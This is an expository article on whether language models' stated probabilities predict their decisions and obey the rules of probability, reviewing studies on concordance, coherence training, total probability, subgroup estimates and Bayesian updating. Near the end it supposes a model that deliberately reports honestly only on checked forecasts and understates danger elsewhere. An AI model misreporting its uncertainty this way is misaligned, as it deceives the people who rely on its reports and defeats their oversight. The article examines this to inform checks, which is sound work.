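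The request was only for reasoning, so that the later answers would not simply repeat a number given earlier. But the reasoning could still include a number. If some of it contained an estimate such as "around 20%", the answers after it would cluster because they repeated that estimate.

In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 answers after each. They then tested how well some answers could be predicted from others, given either after the same reasoning or after different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were usually better, sometimes substantially, when the answers followed the same reasoning, but they were generally still useful when the reasoning differed. Part of what predicts the answers therefore stays the same across conversations, and part arises within each one. A probability given in one conversation and a decision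 made in another will probably not match completely, even if the model is coherent.

### The scale of the hidden number

Smolin and Wilder define the scale of the hidden number by the stated probability, so the predictions could be accurate even if the model halved every estimate before reporting it.

The matched prompts partly test this because they specify the threshold. If such a model followed instructions, its inferred threshold would be about 17% when the prompt specified 33.3%. The strongest models' inferred thresholds were close to the specified ones, so their reports and decisions appear to share a scale. However, these data can't show whether a model distorted its estimate before both reporting and deciding.

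The concordance scores compare a model's answers with one another, not with the patient's actual condition, so they do not measure accuracy. If a model overestimated every patient's risk by 20 points and acted on those estimates, its decisions would be predictable even though its estimates were wrong.

A simple medical calculator that computed a risk and compared it with each threshold would also score perfectly on this test. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator's formula explains its behaviour more simply than attributing beliefs to it would, while no one has such a short explanation of a language model's behaviour. On this view, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on which other explanations are available. Either way, an observer can use the model's stated probability to predict its decisions.

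A model's choices can be predicted even if the model does not know why it made them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave small models choices between two options with four attributes, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 80% of new ones. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one with the most influence in the formula in only 61% of cases.

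The formula may explain some of that mismatch, since it also got a fifth of the choices wrong. The figure ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning when choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning when choosing policies. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. But a model's account of its reasons is a different kind of report from its probability, so good predictions from the probability don't show that the account is accurate.

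Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about yes-or-no events and left other kinds of task for future work. An agent that spends hours on a project makes many decisions that depend on one another, and it may change its estimates as it works. One number per case may not predict that agent's decisions as well as it predicts single decisions.

### Why strict sufficiency can still fail

Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities failed the strict test of sufficiency in every combination of task and model setting. This is compatible with the high concordance, which measures how well the stated probability predicts the choices, because sufficiency concerns what the choices reveal about the illness. A stated probability could predict nearly all of a model's diagnoses, and the few exceptions could still help show who is ill.

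Smolin and Wilder also ran their own sufficiency test, which measures how much a decision adds to the information $z$ already gives an observer about the true outcome. They took half the average change in the predicted chance of the event once the observer learns the decision, then divided it by how common the event is. The result averaged less than 5% for the most capable models.

In the kidney cases, where 18.2% of the test patients had the disease, 5% corresponds to an average change of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 4.8 points in Werewolf and about 4 in the forecasts. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a stated risk of 30%, learning the diagnosis would change the predicted risk by 16 points on average.

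Smolin and Wilder's test was easier to pass than that of Yamin and colleagues, who used one stated probability at a time. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from all 16 answers, which averages out much of the chance variation in any one report. Those answers include the decision under test, so $z$ already contains some information about it. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. Together they suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what its decisions reveal, and that it can leave out more in some domains, as it did for heart disease.

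### Training a model to act on its own estimate

Small models, which follow their stated probabilities less closely, can learn to do better. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets, such as a student who might drop out of university or a machine that might fail, and used each model's own estimate as the training target:

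1. The model reads a case with no mention of a decision and states a probability. It does this five times, and the researchers take the average.
2. They add two possible actions and the cost of each kind of mistake, and calculate the threshold.
3. They train the model to repeat its average probability and choose the action that follows from it.

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a student will drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for intervening is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, and the target is "30%, intervene". If the costs are reversed, the threshold is 90.9% and the target is "30%, hold". The target does not depend on whether the student dropped out.

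Before training, when the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply. When the prompt asked them to reason first, this share fell to between 5% and 8% for the three most coherent models but stayed at 15% to 50% for the others. A model can more easily be consistent if it writes down an estimate and compares it with the threshold before it answers. Smolin and Wilder's prompts always asked for reasoning, so their findings may not extend to answers given without it.

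Training reduced the contradictions in every model that answered without reasoning. With reasoning, three of the trained models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs appeared in a familiar form. The models also applied the rule about as well to new subjects as to those used in training.

The models had more trouble with new ways of presenting the costs. The researchers used eight ways, including insurance, bets and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome. When they left a class of these out of training, such as bets and trades, the models that answered without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions in that class. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on such unfamiliar forms than they had before training, when they were only told to reason. They had apparently learned to handle particular kinds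 of payoff more than a general rule.

The second fault was that probabilities changed when costs appeared, even though the evidence stayed the same. Without reasoning, the untrained models' estimates moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would produce. Training cut this to between 2 and 12 points. Transfer followed the opposite pattern from the first fault. New forms of payoff added at most two points to the remaining movement, while new subjects doubled or tripled it.

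Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models can detect when a prompt lacks the information needed to justify a decision. In half of the prompts, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response to these prompts was to identify what was missing and make no choice. Untrained models answering without reasoning identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model was correct in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

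The models that learned to spot missing costs made worse decisions when no costs were missing. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained versions of each model, one to check whether the costs were complete and one to make the decision if they were. This combination gave the best overall results for five of the six models, which handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly.

None of these measures shows whether accuracy fell. They compare a model's probability with its own earlier estimate, and its action with its probability, so they measure only coherence, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model wrongly gives a failing student a 5% chance of dropping out, the training teaches it to repeat the 5% and withhold support.

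## Whether stated probabilities agree with one another

An observer can also compare a model's stated probabilities with one another, without needing a decision or a known outcome. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, it should give a 30% chance of a dry day. If it gives a 45% chance of a dry day in a separate conversation, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, whether or not it rains.

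### Three answers that imply a fourth

The law of total probability makes it possible to check answers that are less obviously connected. Suppose a company may lose a lawsuit and its share price may fall. A model states a 40% chance that the company loses, a 50% chance of a fall if it loses and a 30% chance of a fall if it wins. With $z$ for losing the lawsuit and $X$ for the fall in price, these answers imply

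$$P(X) = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.38.$$

If the model gives 0.30 when someone asks directly about the share price, the two figures differ by 0.08.

The gap is not enough to identify which answer is wrong. Lowering the chance of a fall after a win from 30% to about 17% would close it, and so would lowering the chance of a fall after a loss from 50% to 30%. The direct answer equals the model's 30% chance of a fall after a win, so the model may have answered as if the company were certain to win, but the four numbers alone are not enough to confirm this.

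A model that traded at these prices would lose money for certain. An opponent could pay it 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the price falls. The opponent would then sell the model two bets that each pay a dollar on the same fall. One costs 50 cents and applies only if the company loses the lawsuit, the other costs 30 cents and applies only if it wins, and the opponent refunds whichever does not apply. The opponent would also charge the model 8 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if the company loses. In all four possible outcomes, the opponent ends up 8 cents ahead.

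Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls create separate contexts, so the rules of probability alone don't require the answers to agree. Matta and colleagues hold that separate prompts still estimate related quantities, so a model that gives one answer a confidence of 0.9 and a rival answer 0.8 has made a logical error even if it never saw both numbers together. The disagreement matters little to a user who wants one number for the chance that a price will fall, because that number is useful only if it doesn't depend on which related question the user asked.

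### How large a gap rounding and noise would produce

A perfectly coherent model can still fail the comparison if it rounds its answers. Rounding to the nearest ten points turns the 38% into 40%, a gap of two points. For probabilities near those in the lawsuit example, rounding to the nearest five points typically produces a gap of about two points and never more than six, so it could not explain a gap of eight.

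Random variation can be much larger. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same medical prompt, a model's stated probability had a standard deviation of about ten points. If the model's answers about the lawsuit varied that much around coherent averages, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the gap in points would be

$$10 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 12.5.$$

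The 1 is the weight on the direct answer, the 0.4 and 0.6 are the weights on the two conditional answers, and the 0.2 is the difference between those two answers, which determines how much an error in the lawsuit's probability affects the gap. The average gap would then be about ten points in either direction, so a single gap of eight would be unremarkable. Averaging ten calls for each question would reduce the standard deviation of the gap to about four points, and a gap of eight would then be hard to attribute to chance.

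*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether two ways of estimating how much more a model values one offer than another agree on average. The estimates don't have to agree on every call, and the paper counts a mismatch only when the confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero. A model that passes this test on a few questions may still be inconsistent on others.

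### Sums that should equal zero

Random errors also tend to cancel across many questions, so a gap that usually has the same sign needs another explanation. Zhu and Griffiths found such gaps in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked the models about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". Most of the others were political, economic or technological, such as Britain leaving the EU and Greece leaving the EU.

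For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of at least one, and of each without the other. They combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two of them are

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B),$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

People's answers fail these tests systematically. Sums like $Z_1$, which add as many probabilities as they subtract, are near zero on average. Sums like $Z_3$, which add one more than they subtract, are too high, and those that add two more are too high by about twice as much. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four language models. Larger models and lower temperatures gave smaller deviations, but no model was perfectly coherent.

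A pull towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement, a person imagines $N$ examples of an event and combines them with a prior expectation whose strength is $\beta$. If the person's underlying probability is $\theta$, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With eight examples and $\beta$ at 1, every answer is 80% of the underlying probability plus 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are coherent, with 0.3 for $A$, 0.2 for $B$ without $A$, and 0.5 for at least one of $A$ and $B$. The answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and $Z_3$ is 0.10. The extra 0.1 in each answer cancels in $Z_1$, which adds as many answers as it subtracts.

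A rival theory explains the same pull as the result of noise that corrupts the imagined examples. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they see next-word prediction as a form of Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that the models' answers fit both theories. The evidence that the pull exists is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

This bias would barely show in the lawsuit example. If a model shrank the coherent answers in the same way, it would give a probability of 0.42 for losing the lawsuit, and probabilities for a fall in price of 0.50 after a loss and 0.34 after a win. Together these imply an overall probability of 0.407 for a fall in price, close to the model's direct answer of 0.404. The law of total probability takes a weighted average, and pulling every answer toward 50% in the same way has about the same effect on the average. A model can therefore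 satisfy the law closely and still give answers that are too near 50%.

### Coherent but wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, as in Zhu and Griffiths's example of a judge who gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, because the true probabilities obey the rules of probability.

Coherence and accuracy are still connected. Zhu and Griffiths cite a theorem by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. For example, if a judge gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each, changing both to 0.5 lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50 whichever side comes up. But some coherent sets are less accurate than incoherent ones. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also add up to 1, but for a fair coin they are much less accurate on average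 than 0.6 and 0.6.

### Hidden causes in frontier models

Current models mostly pass the simplest consistency checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models and found that their probabilities for a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Some of the models did worse when he tested the law of total probability with a cause that the model had to infer.

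In one problem, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt gives the sources' past records but not which kind each one is. The correct chance that the plant will close is 30.7%. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, has reported that the plant will stay open, and it has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The average of these two, weighted by the chance of each case, is again 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call.

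Other problems involve a faulty machine, or claims that are true only if several smaller claims are all true. Some prompts give every number, while others use only words such as "usually", so the model has to supply its own numbers. The main comparison covers 90 problems.

Potash measures the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the lawsuit example is 0.36.

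He also put some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that vary with the wording from gaps that remain. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap for question $i$ over its three wordings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, the size of the persistent part is

$$\sqrt{\text{mean}(\bar r_i^2) - \sigma^2/3}.$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers. A model with gaps of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 under the three wordings is unstable but coherent on average, whereas the judgements of a model with gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 conflict in the same direction under all three wordings.

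| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) | Variation between wordings, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
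| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and uses a subset of the questions. This happens with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is almost exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

The average gap for each of the two most coherent models is at most about two percentage points, which rounding to the nearest five points could produce. Potash contrasts GLM 5.3, whose gaps mostly scatter around zero, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose gaps persist. Averaging repeated answers should therefore help GLM 5.3 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the contrast is tentative because the two models' intervals overlap widely and the estimates rest on only 57 problems.

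All seven models are nearly exact when the prompt states every number and the problem is a plain calculation. The gaps are largest when a claim depends on several others and the prompt describes the sources only in words, averaging 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same two models have gaps of only about 0.1 on machine faults described in words, so verbal descriptions alone are not the main difficulty. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the least, and when different wordings of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

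### Why Scientist AI needs the two answers to match

Potash chose this test because of Scientist AI, a proposal from the research organisation LawZero for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. The Predictor can answer directly, or another part can first propose explanations of the evidence. In that case, the Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the statement would be if that explanation were true, and the system averages the results.

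These are the two sides of the law of total probability. If they disagree, the answer depends on how the system breaks up the question. With the numbers from the lawsuit example, a rule that blocked any action with more than a 35% chance of harm would allow the action based on the direct answer of 30% but block it based on the average of 38%. LawZero's researchers expect direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent", which is partly why they introduced the averaging. They also designed the training to penalise inconsistencies between explanations.

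None of the seven models had this training, so their errors are not evidence that the training would fail. But the errors do suggest that a developer who built the same system from any current model could not assume that the two answers would match. A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because the persistent gaps differ from question to question.

### A large gap as a warning

A user can compute the gap without knowing the right answer, and can use it to judge when to be careful with the direct answer. In Potash's data, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer for every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

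A small gap is weaker evidence that the direct answers are accurate. Even when the gap was below 0.1, those answers were wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly five to ten percentage points near 50%. Part of that error comes from prompts that use words like "usually" or "rare" instead of numbers, because the right answer depends on hidden numbers that the model can only guess.

The gap also doesn't indicate which answer to keep. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's implied answer was closer to the truth than its direct one in 64% of cases, but Claude Haiku 5.5's was closer in only 28%. Across all questions, the implied answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing every direct answer with the implied one would worsen more answers than it improved.

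One of Potash's problems concerns 300 batteries, made on two production lines and charged either slowly or fast. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly stated the share of batteries from each line and how often slowly charged batteries from each line kept their capacity. These figures imply that 60.5% would keep their capacity if all the batteries were charged slowly, but when asked for that percentage directly, the model incorrectly answered 67.35%. That is the rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the line that did better under slow charging.

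### Splitting a population

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found a more general failure of models to use knowledge of the parts when estimating the whole. They split a population in two, then repeatedly split each part again. At each level, they describe every group to the model, ask for an estimate, and average the estimates, weighted by group size. A coherent model would give the same combined estimate at every level.

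Suppose a model gives the estimates below of support for a policy. The two halves of the population are younger and older adults. The four groups come from splitting each half into people with a degree (20% of the whole population) and people without one (30%).

| Level | Estimates | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 60% | 60% |
| Two halves | 66%, 50% | 58% |
| Four groups | 75%, 50%, 60%, 35% | 52.5% |

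If a real survey found 50% support, the total from the four groups would be the most accurate. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the "macro fallacy". They found widespread inconsistency across a range of subjects and frontier models. When they had models answer as members of a population, totals built from small groups were often closer to human survey data than the direct estimate, even when they changed the tree or the task. They conclude that models have relevant information about subgroups but do not reliably use it when estimating for the whole population.

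Averaging could produce some of the improvement without any such knowledge. A total built from 16 groups combines 16 answers, whose random errors partly cancel, whereas a direct estimate may come from only one answer. It would be fairer to compare the total with the average of 16 direct estimates. Models also tend to put too much weight on the most common answer, and if that answer differs between groups, combining the groups restores some of the spread.

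A model can also estimate the total accurately while being seriously wrong about every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a population in which one half supports a policy by 80% to 20% and the other half opposes it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two halves gets the total exactly right, at 50%, but its estimate for each half has a total variation distance of 0.6 from the true distribution.

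In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and overstated them on others.

This is compatible with the macro fallacy because the two studies used different baselines. Ratto used the true average from the survey, which the model doesn't have, while Wolf and colleagues used the model's own estimate of the average. A model's subgroup answers can be less accurate than the true average and still combine into a better overall estimate than its direct guess.

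Models may also reproduce how groups differ while getting the general level wrong. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports simulated answers for 30 demographic groups that were no more accurate than the national results. After the researchers removed the error common to all groups, the remaining differences between groups correlated with the human differences at 0.54 for one model and 0.83 for another. These correlations are upper limits because the researchers chose groups that covered a wide range of differences from the national average. Combining the groups would not correct the shared error, which would remain in the total.

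### Decisions that follow incoherent probabilities

In the medical study that compared models' reports with their diagnoses, Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reports obeyed the law of total probability, which they call the law of iterated expectation. They left one detail, such as a personal characteristic, out of a patient's description and asked the model for the risk. They then asked how likely each possible value of that detail was and what the risk would be for each value. The average of those risks, weighted by the likelihood of each value, should equal the first answer.

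They divided each gap by the stated risk, so a gap of four points counts as 0.4 for a patient at 10% and 0.08 for one at 50%. For comparison, they trained random forests to predict the same quantities from the true frequencies. The language models were typically much less consistent than these predictors, and no model did best on all four tasks. Some of the difference may be noise, since a trained random forest always gives the same prediction for the same patient, while the language models' answers vary between calls.

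Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Yamin and colleagues had expected that a model might have one property without the other, because an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability and act on each of them. For instance, a model might put a patient's risk at 30% without knowing her age, but at 40% if told she is over 50 and also at 40% if told she is under 50. If it bases its diagnosis on the number it has just stated, its decisions follow its reports, but any mention of her age makes a diagnosis more likely, so a doctor would get different advice depending on whether the record included that irrelevant detail.

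### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how a probability should change when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability:

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(X)\,P(E \mid X)}{P(X)\,P(E \mid X) + P(\text{not } X)\,P(E \mid \text{not } X)}.$$

In the problem about the textile plant, the chance of closure before any reports is 30%. If a careful source with 85% accuracy then reports that the plant will close, the chance should rise to 0.255/0.36, or 71%. The same report from a careless source should raise it only to 34%. If a model accepts the 30% and the 85% but gives 50% after the careful source's report, its probabilities are inconsistent.

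The model also has to update its probability that a source is careful. This probability should start at 65%, the proportion of careful sources given in the prompt, and rise to 94% if all five of the source's checked reports were correct.

Potash's results suggest that current models can apply Bayes' rule well when they have the numbers. On prompts that stated every number, the average error in the final answer was 0.09 log-odds across the seven models, or about two percentage points near 50%. On prompts that used words, it was 0.69. The earlier models that Pal and colleagues tested on diabetes records had to supply all the numbers themselves, and their updates were often far from what Bayes' rule implied. The two studies differ too much to show whether models have improved, but both fit the view that models find it harder to judge the strength of evidence than to apply the formula.

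A model may also apply Bayes' rule itself but judge a person harshly for doing the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models performed about as well as people on a Bayesian reasoning task, though they followed rules more rigidly. When they had to judge the competence and morality of a person who had given the same kind of answer, they judged that person negatively, as human participants do, but more strongly. How a model judges someone else's estimate is therefore a poor guide to the estimate it would give itself.

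Phrasing can also interfere with how a model updates its probabilities, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* proposes a way to detect this. One prompt gives the model an earlier probability that a claim is true, say 70%, and other people's estimates of 60% and 80%. The model then gives a revised probability. A second prompt presents the same information about the opposite claim, so the numbers become 30%, 40% and 20%. The two revised probabilities should add up to 100%. If the model answers 75% to the first prompt and 35% to the second, the total is 110%, which means the model favoured whichever claim the prompt presented.

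Software can force a set of updated probabilities to add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a game in which a model identifies an animal by asking questions. For each candidate, the researchers obtain the probability that the animal fits all the answers so far, drop any candidate below 0.2, and rescale the rest. If three animals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the third is dropped and the others get 60% and 40%. The results add up to 1 even if the model wrongly gave a high score to an animal that an earlier answer rules out.

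## When a model's report of its uncertainty can be trusted

One argument against trusting a model's stated probabilities is that they deserve trust only if they reflect what governs the model's behaviour, and experiments show that stated probabilities and behaviour differ.

Keeling and Street (2024) give a more general reason for doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They think language models plausibly have degrees of confidence, although the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models do, the figures researchers attribute to them may generally be false, because the methods used to measure confidence may not track the truth. This doubt also weakens the argument for distrust, because a bet or a token weight is a measurement too, so a mismatch with the stated probability doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

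### Forecasts with a track record

A forecast can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the forecaster behaves. If it rains on 30% of the days for which a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain, a farmer can plan by the forecasts without knowing whether the service's staff act on them. A reader can use a model's forecasts in the same way if someone has compared its past forecasts with outcomes. The first premise of the argument is therefore false for a reader who only wants to know about the world.

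Calibration alone is not enough, since a model can achieve it by always giving the average rate. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower is better, but what counts as low depends on the questions. Answering 5% every time scores 0.0475 if 5% of the questions resolve as "yes", and answering 50% every time scores 0.25 if half of them do. A score of 0.10 is therefore worse than a constant answer's score in the first case and much better in the second. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which the models had to answer without looking anything up.

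A model's track record is good evidence only for the kinds of cases it includes. A hospital that has checked a model's forecasts for adults has little evidence about its forecasts for children. Some people want to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether a trading agent will go ahead with a risky purchase. They need a report that reflects what governs that behaviour.

### How large the gap is

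In medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, stated probabilities failed the strict test of sufficiency every time. Smolin and Wilder, however, could predict the best models' decisions from one stated probability almost as well as from all the models' other answers. Both results can be right, because the first tests for strict sufficiency and the second measures how well decisions can be predicted.

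The gap also varies between otherwise similar models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared agents built on four frontier models over the tournament's 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and betting discipline. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss the difference that mattered most for their bets.

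### The human comparison

People's probability judgements are also inconsistent, yet few would call them worthless. How much this supports trusting models' estimates depends on how their inconsistency compares with people's.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split each of 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, into two pairs of sentences. One pair was "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". For each of the 210 pairs, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair 30 times.

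The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, though people often did. The models' answers almost always varied less than people's, and for Gemini 3 this was true of every pair. In a follow-up with 30 of the pairs, more reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's median rating. Raising the temperature tended to produce gibberish before the answers varied as much as people's.

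Kamath and colleagues link the shortage of middling ratings from models to other evidence that models are overconfident. The data aren't enough to establish overconfidence here, because nobody knows how often crops perish after a drought. If people say 60% and a model says 90%, the model may be more accurate. Also, whenever people's median rating for a sentence was near 50, their individual ratings were widely spread, so a middling median is partly a sign of disagreement.

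The difference in variation is also hard to interpret, because it compares 30 answers from one model with answers from about 30 different people. To compare consistency, researchers would have to ask the same person to rate the same pair again after a delay. When 30 new participants rated the 30 pairs, their average ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.98. But averages can agree this closely even if each person's ratings are quite inconsistent.

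Human inconsistency is a fair standard for models when answering the claim that inconsistent answers rule out belief. It is also fair when a model would replace a human judge, provided that both forecast the same cases and someone checks the outcomes. It does not justify relying on a model whose record nobody has checked. A patient can ask another doctor, who will probably make different mistakes, but thousands of people may ask one model the same question and get the same wrong number. The low variation that Kamath and colleagues found makes this problem worse. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but a new group of people still matched those ratings better.

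### Four kinds of report

A calibrated report can omit information that the model uses in its decision, as in the example of the 100 patients who all received a stated risk of 30%. The number is still useful for planning, since a hospital that needs a bed for each ill patient can prepare 30. But it is a weak basis for choosing whom to treat, and it cannot explain why the model diagnosed one patient and not another. Recalibration does not help, because any adjustment gives every patient at 30% the same new number. The missing information has to come from another source, such as the model's decisions or further reports.

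An overconfident report that the model also acts on has the opposite fault. Report and decision agree, and both are wrong. The best evidence that this happens comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, where a model's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it would later abstain than to whether its answer was right. The study measures the difference in AUROC:

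$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Across eight models, the gap averaged 0.16. For calibrated token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

A model would also produce a gap if its confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness and it abstained whenever that confidence fell below some level. The study therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The paper concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for it. However, a model could produce a similar result by using the same flawed estimate of correctness to state its confidence and to decide whether to abstain. Under either explanation, something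 other than evidence about the answer affects both the stated confidence and the decision.

Such a report remains useful for predicting what the model will do. To use it as a probability, a reader needs to know how often the model's answers are right at each level of stated confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right 60% of the time, the reader can treat 90% as 60%. This correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and that ranking was weak. In the models without reasoning, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time.

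A model can also state the correct odds but be unable to choose according to them. GPT-4o, for example, could describe a 70/30 split but then gave the same answer in every call. Such a model's stated odds are still usable as advice, or as input to an ordinary program that makes the random draws, but they don't predict the model's own choices. If a tax office told the model to select each return for audit with 10% probability, it might correctly repeat the 10% and then select none. This mismatch would not suggest that the model had lied about the odds.

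In the last case, a model deliberately misreports its uncertainty but passes every behavioural test. For instance, it might report honestly on the forecasts it expects people to check and understate the danger in the rest. People can still use its reports for the questions they check, but they cannot safely use them for anything else, including decisions about how much freedom to give the model. This case is hypothetical, but it means that passing every behavioural test does not prove that a model reports its uncertainty honestly when no one checks.

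### Four checks

Each of the four checks below detects a different fault. All of them require repeated calls, because a model's answers to the same prompt can easily differ by ten points.

| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reports with outcomes | Readers can't take the numbers at face value for this kind of case | Whether the numbers distinguish between cases, and whether they hold for other kinds |
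| Ask for the report and the decision in separate conversations | The decision depends on information, preferences or chance variation that the report omits | Whether both rest on the same mistake or the same distortion |
| Vary the framing | The answer depends on the wording as well as the evidence | Whether the stable answer is right |
| Split the question into parts | At least one of the stated probabilities is wrong | Whether a coherent set of answers is right |

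Only the comparison with outcomes tests accuracy directly. The other checks are most useful when outcomes are late or unavailable, as with a forecast about 2040.

### A person reading a probability before deciding

A doctor who uses a model's estimate to make her own decision needs it to be accurate for patients like hers, but she doesn't need the model to act on it. The most important check is therefore to compare estimates with outcomes, which the hospital has to do because one doctor sees too few cases. The next is to vary how the question is framed. If the estimate changes from 20% to 40% when she lists the symptoms in a different order, neither figure is a safe basis for treatment. For a one-off question with no comparable record, she can split it into parts and treat a large gap between the direct estimate and the one implied by the parts as a warning. A mismatch between the estimate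 and the model's own decisions matters less to her, although it suggests that the model has relevant information that the estimate doesn't reflect.

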